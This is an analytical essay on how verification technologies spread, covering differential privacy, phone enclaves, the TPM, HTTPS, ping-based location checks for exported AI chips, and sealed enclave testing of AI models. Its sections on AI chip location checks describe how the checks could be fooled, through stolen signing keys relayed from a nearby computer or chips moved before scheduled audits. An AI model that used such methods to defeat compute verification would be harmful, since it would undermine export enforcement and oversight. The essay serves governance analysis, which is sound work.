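Differential privacy was slow to spread because organizations had to choose an epsilon, decide which users would have to accept less accurate figures, and find someone senior enough to enforce both decisions. The delay was not due to slow chips or a missing theorem. By 2014 the field had a standard textbook, and *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (Dwork and Roth, 2014) already called the literature vast.

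A sceptic can reply that lost accuracy is itself a technical barrier, because even with unlimited money and goodwill the clinic could not publish its count at ε = 0.1 without an average error of 10. Better engineering will not remove this barrier either. Mathematicians had shown by 2003 that publishing too many answers too accurately lets others rebuild the data.

The reply is right about small groups. A tribal government with 40 members in a district, for example, needs the exact number, and no amount of research will let the technique provide both that and a strong privacy guarantee. The reply is also right about part of AI training, where few commercial developers would accept VaultGemma's five-year lag.

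The trade-off between privacy and accuracy is a weak explanation for the delay, though. It was as severe in 2008, when the Census Bureau accepted it for commuting maps, as in 2017, when the Bureau announced it would use differential privacy for the census. Better algorithms have eased it a little since. The trade-off also applies to coarsening and suppression, so it cannot explain why anyone preferred them. In 2021, the Bureau kept largely the same method of adding noise but raised epsilon from 4.5 to 19.61 in a few months, because it changed its mind about whose complaints mattered more.

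Every deployment in the table had a sponsor who held the data or wrote the software that collected it, and who could overrule objections. Google and Apple, for example, needed nobody's agreement to add noise to reports from their own products. The pattern is only suggestive, because these are the well-known cases and organisations that tried the technique and gave up are hard to count. Relying on a sponsor also made the method easy to remove from the census, where a chief scientist could introduce it without an act of Congress and a cabinet secretary could end its use with one signature.

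One group of products is exempt from the ban for now. The Bureau makes them from unemployment insurance records supplied by the states, and some of its agreements with the states require it to add noise. It says it will keep adding noise until the parties update those agreements. OnTheMap draws on the same records, so the oldest government use of differential privacy may outlast the newest. An AI verification scheme that rested on one regulator's policy would be as vulnerable as the census was, whereas a requirement written into an agreement with another party could not be removed without that party's consent.

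## Security technologies that spread quickly

Unlike the privacy technologies, some security technologies, such as enclaves in phones and encryption on the web, covered most of their market in about five years. The Trusted Platform Module, a security chip, reached almost every new PC, but hardly anyone uses it for the remote checks its designers intended.

### Enclaves in phones

Apple introduced its Secure Enclave with the iPhone 5s in 2013, two years before Intel brought SGX to PCs. According to Apple's *The Secure Enclave*, every iPhone since then has had one. The enclave is a separate processor on the phone's main chip that mainly protects the owner's files if someone takes the phone. Each chip contains a random number that neither Apple nor its suppliers can read. The enclave combines this number with the owner's passcode to produce the keys that encrypt the files, so the files can't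 be read if the storage is moved to another phone. On phones designed since autumn 2020, a separate component counts wrong passcodes and erases the protected data after too many.

That component also detects physical tampering, which commercial server enclaves mostly do not. Some defence against a person holding the device is therefore affordable in a mass-market product, although a phone thief has far fewer resources than a state.

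To use the iPhone's Secure Enclave, the owner only has to choose a passcode. Apple designs the chip, the phone and the operating system, so it needed no other company's agreement to add the enclave. *KeyDroid* (Blessing, Anderson and Beresford, 2026) cites an estimate that 96% of iPhones had a secure element, a processor separate from the main one, by 2023. Most of the spread probably happened earlier. The enclave first appeared in the iPhone 5s in 2013, and iOS 11, released in 2017, required a 5s or later, so within four years every iPhone with up-to-date software had one.

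The same estimate for Android phones in 2023 was only 45%. Google put its first secure element in its own Pixel 3 in 2018, but many companies make Android phones, at very different prices, and Google could only encourage them to do the same.

Google had more success with a cheaper kind of enclave inside the main processor. Almost all modern phones have one. Most of these enclaves use Arm's TrustZone, which, as Ménétrey and colleagues note, has no remote attestation of its own. Google added key attestation in Android 7.0 in 2016. The Android Open Source Project's *Key and ID attestation* explains that before then, an app or a remote server could not reliably tell whether a key was in hardware. The project then required key attestation on every device that shipped with Android 8.0 or later.

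The Android 9 rules in the Android Open Source Project's *Keys and Credentials* exempt phones launched on earlier versions from supporting attestation, so attestation spread as people replaced their phones. The rules also tell manufacturers to share each attestation key among many phones, for example 100,000, so that nobody can use the key to track one person. An AI verifier would need a separate key in each chip, as in NVIDIA's H100, because it could not count chips that all signed with the same key.

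App developers have made little use of this hardware. Blessing and colleagues analysed 490,119 Android apps and compared their code with what the developers told Google's app store about the data they collect. Of the apps whose developers reported collecting sensitive data, 56.3% did not use the phone's secure hardware at all, and only 5.0% contained any reference to the secure element.

Slow hardware explains only the second figure. On Google's Pixel 8, the secure element took about three seconds to encrypt one mebibyte of data and more than nine seconds to generate a pair of keys. The enclave in the main processor was noticeably slower than ordinary software only for amounts above five mebibytes. The 56.3% is more likely due to Android's older encryption functions, which keep keys in software unless the developer specifies otherwise. In apps that did use the hardware, 94.7% of the places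 in the code that set up a key were in components written by other companies, so many developers may have got the protection without choosing it.

Some of the apps that didn't use the phone's secure hardware may have lost little, because an app that sends everything it collects to a server may have no valuable key on the phone. Even so, apps used the hardware far less than the phone's own functions did. Apple's file protection relies on the enclave in every iPhone, whereas most of the Android developers who had to ask for the hardware never did.

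### The Trusted Platform Module

The Trusted Platform Module (TPM) stores keys and keeps hashes of the software that a PC loads as it starts. It can sign those hashes so that someone elsewhere can check them. An industry alliance founded in 1999 by Compaq, HP, IBM, Intel and Microsoft designed the TPM, and PC makers began including it in the early 2000s. PCs therefore had the basic parts of remote attestation more than ten years before SGX.

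In 2002 Microsoft announced a more ambitious plan, code-named Palladium, to combine such a chip with a protected area of Windows. The security engineer Ross Anderson warned that this "trusted computing" would move control of a PC from its owner to software and media companies. A film company or a website could refuse to deal with any PC running software it disliked. Richard Stallman, the founder of the free software movement, called it "treacherous computing".

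In 2003, Seth Schoen of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights group, proposed a compromise called "owner override". It would have let a PC's owner make the chip attest to whatever software the owner chose, so that nobody could use attestation to coerce the owner. The same override would defeat AI verification, which needs the feature critics objected to in PCs, evidence that the chip's owner cannot control.

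Microsoft scaled Palladium back. When Windows Vista reached consumers in 2007, the TPM was mainly used to protect the disk encryption key, which involves no outside verifier. PC makers commonly shipped the chip switched off. The TPM's designers also added a way to attest anonymously, which Intel later developed into the group signatures used by SGX.

Availability improved in July 2016, when Microsoft began requiring manufacturers to include version 2.0 of the TPM in new Windows 10 PCs. Windows 11, released in October 2021, officially required the same version, which also affected people who already owned a PC. Many of them had a TPM and only needed to switch it on. Those without one had to buy a new PC, use a workaround or stay on Windows 10, for which Microsoft ended general support in October 2025.

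Windows 11's TPM requirement could make people activate the chip, but it gave outsiders no reason to rely on it. The installer checks that the PC has a TPM and does not need the chip to prove anything to a remote server. Some employers use TPM attestation to check staff laptops, but ordinary banks and shops do not ask for it when customers visit their websites.

Public hostility was one reason, and the difficulty of compiling reference values was another. PCs come with so many combinations of firmware, drivers and start-up software that a bank would struggle to list all the good ones. This should be easier for AI servers, since a few companies design the chips and large operators set up thousands of machines identically. The TPM is therefore better evidence about incentives than about how hard it is to check a data centre.

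### Encryption on the web

HTTPS encrypts traffic between a browser and a website, and is the closest of these cases to remote attestation. The site proves its identity with a certificate from an authority that the browser trusts, and the browser warns the user if the check fails. The check covers only the site's identity, so a phishing site can have a valid certificate, much as a chip can correctly attest that it is running harmful software.

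Netscape introduced HTTPS in the mid-1990s, mainly for payments and passwords, and twenty years later most page loads were still unencrypted. Aas, Barnes and colleagues, in *Let's Encrypt*, describe money and skills as the main obstacles, since encryption had become so fast that it took very little computing power. In 2015 the five largest certificate authorities charged an average of $178 a year for one site's certificate. Installing it often took over an hour for an administrator, who had to repeat the whole process when the certificate expired. A 2013 study found that only 45% of certificates on servers were correctly configured.

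Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit certificate authority that Aas and several of his co-authors helped create, opened to the public in December 2015. It issued free certificates that server software could obtain and renew automatically. Meanwhile, browser makers began to penalise sites without HTTPS.

The Chrome figures below come from Google (2016), Google's *A secure web is here to stay* (2018) and *A milestone for Chrome security*, and *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025). The Firefox figures come from *The State of https Adoption on the Web* (Kerschbaumer, Braun and colleagues, 2025), written at Mozilla, which makes Firefox, with access to the browser's own data.

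| Date | Browser | Share protected by HTTPS |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Firefox | Under 30% of page loads |
| 2015 | Chrome | 30–45% of page loads |
| November 2016 | Chrome on desktops | More than half of page loads |
| February 2018 | Chrome | Over 68% of traffic on Android and Windows, over 78% on ChromeOS and Mac |
| July 2018 | Chrome | 76% of traffic on Android, 85% on ChromeOS |
| About 2020 | Chrome | 95–99% of page loads |
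| End of 2024 | Firefox | Over 80% of page loads |

Kerschbaumer and colleagues acknowledge that Firefox's long-running measure understates HTTPS use, and their newer measure puts it at 91.3% on Windows. Let's Encrypt's own accounts give different starting points. ISRG (2025), the nonprofit that runs Let's Encrypt, starts from below 30%, while *A Note from our Executive Director* (Aas, 2025) starts from 39%. On any of these figures, HTTPS went from a minority of page loads to a large majority within about five years.

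Free certificates alone cannot explain the rise of HTTPS. By 2019, Let's Encrypt had issued more than half of all valid certificates, but they were used in only 3.7% of full secure handshakes, the exchanges that open a connection, among users of Firefox's test version. Most traffic goes to large sites, which could always afford a $178 certificate and needed some other reason to do the work of switching. Among the 100 most popular sites, the number using HTTPS by default rose from 37 to 83 in the two years to July 2018.

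Browsers and search engines gave websites several reasons to adopt HTTPS. Google's search engine ranked HTTPS sites higher, and browsers reserved some powerful new features for them. Google also announced in 2016 that Chrome would eventually label every unencrypted site "not secure". Chrome first labeled pages that collected passwords or card numbers, then extended the label to all unencrypted pages in July 2018. By then, 76% of Android traffic was already protected, so the full label came too late to have caused most of the increase, although the announcement and the narrower warnings may have helped. Kerschbaumer and colleagues do not estimate how much each measure contributed, and the available figures are not sufficient to do so.

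For small sites, automation mattered at least as much as the price. Hosting companies such as Squarespace and Wix obtained certificates for all their customers, so the site owners did not have to do anything. The largest of these companies accounted for 34% of the names Let's Encrypt covered.

Let's Encrypt also worked with existing browsers, because an established authority, IdenTrust, vouched for its certificates. A rival system called DANE, published in 2012, needed both browsers and servers to change. No major browser supported it, so servers had little reason to adopt it, and browser makers had no reason to support it while servers did not use it. An AI chip that can attest has the same problem until somebody with authority runs a verifier and acts on the results.

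### Defaults and penalties

Security features spread less when users have to turn them on. Firefox's strictest setting, HTTPS-Only Mode, tries to encrypt every connection and warns the user when it can't. Only about two million people switched it on, and about a third of them switched it off again. A gentler mode, which Firefox uses by default in private windows, falls back to an unencrypted connection without a warning. It accounted for 30.4% of the connections that Firefox or the site upgraded to HTTPS, compared with 2.3% for the strict mode.

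Chrome's equivalent strict setting was optional from 2022 until October 2026, when Google turned it on for everyone (DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues, 2026, *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections*). Chrome now asks for permission before it opens an unencrypted public site that the user has not visited recently. In a trial, the median user saw less than one such warning a week (Thompson and colleagues). The same rule in 2015 would have interrupted people constantly, so Google had to wait until few unencrypted sites remained. A regulator would have a similar problem if it rejected unverified AI chips while most chips in use lacked the verification feature.

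Google now has enough power over the web to set short deadlines. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026), published on 3 December, gives certificate authorities and websites until 15 March 2027 to stop depending on one widely used type of authority key. After that, visitors to sites that still depend on these keys will see a full-page warning. Google can do this because Chrome is the relying party for a large share of the world's web traffic, and a website that loses Chrome's trust loses visitors.

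The table compares the cases by what pushed them and how far they got.

| Technology | Came with the product | On without action by the user | Who could impose it | Penalty for going without | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's Secure Enclave | Yes | Yes, once the owner sets a passcode | Apple | None needed | Relied on |
| Hardware keys for Android apps | Yes | No, developers had to ask | Google, for phone makers | None for apps | Available, relied on by a minority of apps |
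| TPM before 2021 | Increasingly | Often off | Microsoft, for PC makers | None for owners | Available, activated mainly for disk encryption |
| TPM since Windows 11 | Yes | Usually | Microsoft | No official upgrade | Activated, attestation rarely relied on |
| HTTPS before 2015 | No | No | Browser makers, who mostly did not | Little | Relied on for payments and passwords |
| HTTPS since 2016 | Often, through hosting companies | Yes for visitors | Browser makers | Warnings and lower search ranking | Relied on |

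Bundling made each technology available but did not get it widely used. Android's secure hardware and the TPM both shipped on a huge scale but went largely unused where someone had to choose to use them, as did SGX before Intel withdrew it from consumer PCs. Adoption tended to reach only the level that a powerful company required. Microsoft's requirement that a TPM be present achieved only its presence, whereas HTTPS came to be relied on because browser makers required sites to pass a check on every visit. On this evidence, a law that only required AI chips to include location verification would leave that feature unused.

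A powerful sponsor can still fail, as Microsoft did with Palladium, and these cases are a small sample that includes well-known successes. Even so, they suggest that part of the ten to twenty years that the privacy technologies took may have been spent waiting for someone to remove the cost or impose a penalty. HTTPS was a minority technology for about twenty years and then became nearly universal in about five, although its encryption had been good enough for some time before the change. A feature that needs new chips will also be delayed until owners replace their old ones.

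HTTPS also had an advantage that AI verification would lack, because few website owners wanted to stay unencrypted. When Google contacted the companies responsible for the most unencrypted page loads, it found that for many of them the change was not especially hard and had just not received attention. Other gaps come from poverty or from addresses inside private networks, where certificates are hard to get. In early 2025, Firefox users loaded 98.0% of pages over HTTPS in Denmark and 51.2% in Sudan. These gaps matter to the people affected but do not weaken everyone else's protection. A verifier who has to account for all of a developer's chips cannot overlook the last 5%, because a developer with something to hide would put it there.

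## Checking where AI chips are

Export enforcement can work with more gaps than a treaty can. An export office that traces only some smuggled chips can still find the sellers and make smuggling more expensive. This is why the first backers of location verification have been people who want to keep American chips out of China.

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces the export controls. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* quotes Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, who says BIS has no reliable way to know where chips go after the first export. In one case, smugglers moved more than 8,000 AI chips worth $300 million to Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company in six months. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found in September that restricted NVIDIA chips were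 still reaching China, partly through universities and Southeast Asia.

US authorities secretly put tracking devices in shipments of AI chips they considered likely to end up in China, according to a Reuters report cited in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). Such a device works only while it stays with the chips, and a buyer can resell them years after delivery. Location verification instead relies on a response from the chip itself.

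### How reply time limits distance

The verifier sets up servers, called landmarks, in known places. A landmark sends the chip a random number to sign, as in remote attestation, and measures how long the signed reply takes to come back. This exchange is often called a ping.

Signals in optical fibre cover about 200,000 km a second, two-thirds of the speed of light in a vacuum. If *t* is the time in seconds between sending the number and receiving the reply, then

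distance in km ≤ 200,000 × *t* ÷ 2

We divide by two because the signal travels to the chip and back. A reply after 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,000 km of the landmark, and each further millisecond adds 100 km to that limit.

Suppose a company buys chips for a data centre in Singapore and then resells them to someone in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away. A ping from a landmark in Singapore needs at least 26 milliseconds to reach Shenzhen and return. If the landmark receives a signed reply after 4 milliseconds, the chip is within 400 km, so it can't be in China. An ordinary computer left in Singapore couldn't answer for the chip, because it doesn't hold the chip's signing key. It could only forward the ping to Shenzhen and wait for the signed reply.

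Radio links carry signals faster than fibre does, at nearly 300,000 km a second, which would cut the shortest possible round trip to Shenzhen to about 17 milliseconds. A cautious verifier would use that speed in the formula, and the 4-millisecond reply would still rule out China.

A slow reply is much weaker evidence of a chip's location than a fast one, because indirect cable routes and busy network equipment add delay. A chip in Singapore might sometimes take 30 milliseconds to answer. Since these delays can only make a chip look farther away, the verifier can repeat the ping and keep the fastest reply.

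The timing method is therefore better at ruling out locations than at pinpointing a chip. In June 2025, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, recommended that chip designers add software that would let owners prove their chips were outside China (CNAS 2025). A year earlier, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), had compared timing with GPS. Timing gives a much rougher position but is harder to fake, because a nearby transmitter can imitate GPS signals. The paper also concluded that a software-only version looked feasible and fairly cheap, so enforcement would not have to wait for new chips.

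### What CSET recommends

In September 2026, Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published *Tracking AI Chips*, which scored ways to locate a chip on verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. Pings and physical inspections scored higher than other geolocation methods, inventory software, and inspections by post or video. The criteria can conflict. For example, a video inspection is easy to repeat, but the chip's owner decides where to point the camera.

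CSET's preferred system relies on pings, with inspectors following up suspicious results. The researchers expect the cost to be "feasible but non-trivial". CSET's companion cost-benefit analysis found pings more cost-effective than inspections, and recommended adding a small number of visits. The advantage depends on scale, because landmarks and software cost about the same for ten thousand chips as for a million, whereas inspectors have to travel to every site. A rule that covered only a few buyers might therefore do better with inspectors alone.

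The study also proposes that one body keep track of where each chip should be, however many times the chip changes hands. Otherwise, a distributor could blame a reseller for a missing chip, and the reseller could blame the buyer. BIS, the chip designers or a third party could do this. The researchers recommend that a third party certified by BIS run the landmarks and the servers that collect the reports, to avoid conflicts of interest such as a chip designer reporting on its own customers.

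Companies would choose their own method at first. After a testing period, BIS could make the best one compulsory or leave the choice open. The risk is that companies will pick the least demanding method. But a trial would show how often honest owners fail the check, and BIS needs to know that before it penalises anyone.

### Where pings fall short

Feldgoise and his colleagues think that the weaknesses of location checks have received too little attention and limit the net value of any scheme. One weakness is accuracy. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that CSET puts it at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, which corresponds to a delay of a third of a millisecond. Johor Bahru, in Malaysia, is closer than that to central Singapore, so a ping could not reliably show which country a chip was in.

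Chips in countries that border China are even harder to locate. Hanoi is roughly 140 km from the Chinese border, so a landmark there would need a reply within about 1.4 milliseconds to rule out China. That time includes the time the chip takes to sign its reply. A verifier can subtract the usual signing time, but subtracting too much would make a distant chip look near.

A chip that doesn't answer a location check may be smuggled, but it may also be switched off, under repair or behind a strict firewall. Suppose there are a million chips abroad, smugglers have 20,000 of them, and 3% of the rest miss a monthly check for innocent reasons. If none of the smuggled chips answer, about 49,400 chips would miss the check, and about 40% of those would be smuggled. The list would be a useful source of leads, particularly if all the chips from one sale stopped answering at the same time, but it would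 not justify punishing an owner without a visit.

Stolen keys are a more serious problem. Someone who extracted a chip's signing key could put it in a computer in Singapore, which would answer nearby landmarks within a few milliseconds while the chip worked in Shenzhen. This is harder for smugglers than for a government cheating on a treaty, because NVIDIA gives each chip its own key and smugglers would have to extract one for every chip they sold. The landmarks need protection too, since anyone who controls one can report false response times.

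Even a perfect ping shows only where a chip is, not how it is being used, and Washington has had to address use separately. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in a Singapore server, which could be running cloud services for an American company or training models for an intermediary with ties to China. The same article says real-time tracking is infeasible at scale because chips are buried inside servers. That objection is weak against pings, which travel over the server's own network connection.

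A BIS rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 covers remote access. According to *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026), overseas data centres now need a US licence to supply companies based in China with more than 12 million points of processing performance, equivalent to about 760 H100s. Data centres already above the limit have until 17 February 2027. Enforcing the rule depends on knowing who the customers are, which a ping can't show.

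### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican from Arkansas, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. According to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, the bill would have required "chip security mechanisms" on the most advanced AI chips before export, such as regular location checks against a server. Exporters would also have had to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

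The requirement became looser as it went through the US House of Representatives. The House's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (July 2025) counted pings as a security mechanism, but also periodic audits at the buyer's site and an American company's certification that it still controlled all its chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's version of March 2026 kept a similar list and left the choice to the Commerce Department.

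The committee also gave the department more time. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) compares the two versions of the bill. Rehman is a blogger with no legal training but quotes the bill at length.

| Step | May 2025 bill | March 2026 committee text |
|---|---|---|
| Security mechanism on exported chips | 180 days after enactment | One year |
| Rule on reporting failed checks | 180 days | One year |
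| Assessment of stronger mechanisms | One year | Two years |
| Requiring the stronger mechanisms | Compulsory | Optional, within two years of the assessment |

If the president signed the committee's version in December 2026, exporters would need a basic mechanism by December 2027, and stronger ones might not be required until about December 2030, if ever. The department could act sooner in both cases.

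Rehman may be right to assume that pressure from the chip industry lengthened the deadlines, but the one-year limit predates the Semiconductor Industry Association's public opposition in March 2026. Bill Huizenga, a Republican from Michigan, had already included it in an amendment he drafted in August 2025 (US House of Representatives, 2025). His amendment called for a mechanism "that permits location verification". The committee's version calls for one that can show whether a chip has been illegally diverted, "to the maximum extent practicable", and an exporter could argue that an annual audit meets that standard.

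Rehman also objects that the audits are only "periodic". An owner who knows when the auditors are coming can move chips in or out beforehand, which is why nuclear inspectors also make visits at short notice. Another provision allows the Commerce Department to record the location and user of every advanced chip exported, but does not require it to. Such a record would provide part of the independent chip count that attestation lacks, at least for chips outside the United States.

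The bill's supporters also gained support from Foster, the congressman who says NVIDIA told him privately that it could do the tracking. He gave more detail in November 2026, when, Newsroom America reports, he described the company's reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this". He also plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU, and someone would have to verify the licence before the chip could connect.

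### Into the defence bill

Bills like this one often pass as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In June 2026 Huizenga offered an amendment to add a chip security section to the House version (US House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*). By mid-July, Senator Banks' office had circulated a news report that the Senate version would include the Chip Security Act and two other bills aimed at China (Office of Senator Banks, *Tech*, 2026). The AI Overwatch Act would block sales to China of chips as powerful as NVIDIA's Blackwell, and the MATCH Act would restrict sales of the machines that make advanced chips.

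Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, first signalled his support for the three bills on 3 December, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the bills, and only Scott's approval was still missing, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). Scott's committee questioned NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the same day, and Huang acknowledged that people were smuggling computers with NVIDIA chips into China.

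The US House of Representatives' compromise text, *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), is dated 8 December. The next day, the Russian news agency RIA Novosti described two of its chip provisions in *В США ужесточат ограничения на экспорт чипов в Китай* (2026). One caps sales of certain chips to China and Macau at half the volume sold for use in the United States. The other requires the Commerce Department to refuse all licences to export the most advanced chips to companies from countries of concern. The report does not mention location checks.

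As of 9 December 2026, the Chip Security Act is probably in the final defence bill, but this is unconfirmed, and the bill is not yet law. The provisions that RIA Novosti described suggest that at least part of the package survived, and the three bills had moved together since the summer. However, a chip measure can be dropped late in the process. In 2025 NVIDIA lobbied, with White House support, to remove a similar export bill from that year's defence package, and Faisal reports that Senator Jim Banks reminded Huang of this at the hearing.

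### NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence

In December 2025, without waiting for the law, NVIDIA announced Fleet Intelligence, a free, open-source tool that lets customers monitor their GPUs across several data centres and can indicate which country they are in. In May 2026, NVIDIA said the tool's purposes were to map a customer's GPUs, monitor their health and check their integrity cryptographically (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The tool estimates location from data about the servers and from communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

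On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require the tool for neoclouds, firms that buy GPUs mainly to rent them out, outside the United States. Customers would use it to prove the identity and location of their chips in BIS audits, and NVIDIA would keep visiting their sites after delivery. The company said the tool already covered more than 100,000 GPUs.

That is about as many as xAI put into a single data centre in Memphis in 2024, so the tool covers a small part of the chips NVIDIA has sold. The announcement included no start date or list of chip models, and Voltgrid News notes that NVIDIA has not explained what happens to companies that refuse. The tool relies on attestation that works only on the Blackwell and Rubin generations. Every H100 also has a signing key, so that chip may lack only the software.

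Even so, NVIDIA has a lot of power over these customers while chips are scarce. It now demands that neoclouds list their customers before it allocates GPUs to them, according to a report in The Information that Faisal cites. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports a claim that cloud companies in the region must join a monitoring programme to become official partners. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a computer supplier with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that the new American rules were "another hurdle" for honest customers. But he said that if promising to use Fleet Intelligence would help his customers get GPUs approved, "we're going to do it".

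Rudometkin's answer resembles that of website owners after browsers began to penalise sites without HTTPS. The penalty here is losing access to GPUs, and it would weaken if supply caught up with demand or if a rival chipmaker sold without conditions. A law, by contrast, would apply to every American designer's exports. NVIDIA also has an interest in showing Congress that voluntary measures are enough, and it made its announcement three days before Huang's hearing. The plan departs from CSET's design in that NVIDIA would track its own customers with its own tool, and the operators would hold much of the evidence.

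### Objections from China and elsewhere

China's government has treated location checks as a security threat. On 31 July 2025 its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned NVIDIA to explain the alleged risk that its H20 chip, designed for the Chinese market, contained "backdoors", hidden ways for outsiders to gain access or control. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips. NVIDIA denied that its chips contained backdoors. A year later, Beijing condemned the plan to put the three chip bills into the American defence bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

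American supporters reply that the Act would not create a surveillance system. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, points out that companies would hold the location data and would notify the authorities only if they found credible evidence of diversion or tampering. It also rejects comparisons with the Clipper Chip, a 1990s encryption device that let law enforcement read the messages it protected. When pinged, an AI chip only signs a number, which reveals nothing about the owner's data.

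The reply deals with the ping but only partly with the software around it. A chip's owner has to accept NVIDIA's closed firmware and can't be sure that a later update won't add something. Foster's planned bill would go beyond reporting, since a chip without a verified licence could not connect. That is close to the remote control Chinese officials say they fear, so it makes assurances about the present bill less convincing in Beijing. CSIS also asks whether built-in controls would damage trust in American technology among buyers in other countries.

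China's consent matters little for export control, which aims to keep the chips out, but it would be essential for an agreement between the two countries. The timing part would be easy to share, because each side could put its own landmarks near the other's data centres and measure the replies itself. The signing key would be harder, because each government would have to trust certificates issued by the other country's chip designers.

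### The stage location checks have reached

Location checks are available on NVIDIA's two newest generations of GPUs, and customers have activated them on more than 100,000. Activation was voluntary for the first year, so smugglers would not have installed the tool, and many of these GPUs probably belong to operators who wanted to monitor the health of their machines and cared little about proving where they were.

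NVIDIA and BIS have barely begun to rely on location checks. By early December 2026 there was no public case of NVIDIA withholding chips, or BIS denying a licence, because of a failed check. The BIS audits that NVIDIA described could be the first example of such reliance. Even under the committee's version of the Chip Security Act, a failed check would lead only to a report to BIS, and the chip would keep working.

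## Testing a model inside a sealed environment

A location check doesn't show what the model on a chip can do. An outsider has to question the model to find out whether it would help somebody make a pathogen or attack a power grid. But the developer wants to keep the model's weights secret and the tester wants to keep the questions secret, so each is reluctant to run the test on the other's machines.

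### Why one side has had to take a risk

Testers can keep their questions private when a developer publishes its weights, because they can download the model and run it on their own machines. For a closed model, they normally send their questions through the developer's interface, where the developer can read them. Google has relied on contracts and a rule against logging the questions to protect them, according to *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026). In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) say they know of no outside tester who has received a leading developer's unprotected weights so that a test could stay secret.

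Trask and colleagues doubt that contracts are enough, partly because test questions often end up in training data. They cite a 2024 study in which Xu and colleagues found strong signs of this in about half of 31 models. But that study dealt with public maths tests, which a developer can pick up by accident when it collects text from the web. It does not show that developers break promises about private questions, and Trask and colleagues cite no case of that. They argue more convincingly that questions could leak by mistake despite the contract. The tester would probably never find out, because the developer keeps its logs and training data secret.

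### A sealed test, step by step

Suppose a government institute has 200 secret questions and wants to put them to a company's unreleased model. The procedure runs roughly as follows.

1. The company gives the institute a mock model, which accepts the same inputs and returns the same kind of output but contains nothing valuable. The institute writes its test program against the mock.
2. One side rents a server with an enclave and loads software whose source code both can read. The side that rents the server can switch it off but has no other special power over it.
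3. Each side asks the enclave for an attestation and compares the hashes with its own reference values. It gets those values by compiling the published source code itself, which works only if every compilation produces an identical file. Otherwise the institute would know that the enclave was running some fixed program, but not which one.
4. Each side reads the code that the other wants to run. The enclave runs nothing until both have approved it.
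5. When the enclave started, it created a pair of keys and put the public one in its attestation. The company uses that key to send its weights in encrypted form, and the institute does the same with its questions. Only the enclave can decrypt them.
6. The model answers the questions inside the enclave. Only the result that the two sides agreed on leaves, and it goes to whichever of them they chose beforehand.
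7. The enclave shuts down, and the keys to its memory disappear.

The fourth step is the hardest because the code can be secret too. The program that runs a model shows how its designers built it, and a grading program shows what the tester is looking for. Trask and colleagues let each side black out parts of its code if those parts use only approved basic operations, such as adding two tables of numbers, that cannot send data anywhere. Software in the enclave checks that the hidden parts use only these operations, so the institute can approve code it cannot fully read.

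The agreed result also has to be small. A score out of 200 has 201 possible values, so it carries less than eight bits of information, while a large model's weights take up trillions of bits. A dishonest test program could not leak the weights in one score, but it could leak much more if the result included pages of text.

### The trials so far

Most of the trials have used PySyft, a program from OpenMined, a nonprofit that has worked on private computing since 2017. In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe a 2024 rehearsal with the UK AI Safety Institute and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's questions.

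With everyone on one call, the group needed 28 minutes to write, approve and run the test. Computing and data transfer took 71 seconds, and people spent the rest reading the code and agreeing on it.

A year later, in *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) at Cambridge tested a model without a confidential GPU. They ran an eight-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 in an enclave on Amazon's cloud that used only ordinary processor cores. The model produced 1.84 tokens a second, against 202 on an unprotected GPU, and cost about 48 times as much per token. The paper's introduction gives 21.7 times, but that figure is for an ordinary processor without the enclave, which more than doubled the cost. They estimate that confidential GPUs could cut the overhead to about five times.

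The team stored each weight in 4 bits to fit the model into the enclave. Its score on a general knowledge test fell to 51.4%, compared with 58.9% for the fuller version on the GPU. An auditor who tests a compressed model is therefore testing something slightly different from the model the public uses.

In August 2026 Google ran the first sealed tests in which both sides had real secrets. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit founded that January, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on unused questions about weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm from AILuminate, a safety test run by the industry group MLCommons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then tested the same model with its own questions about harmful content in Singapore.

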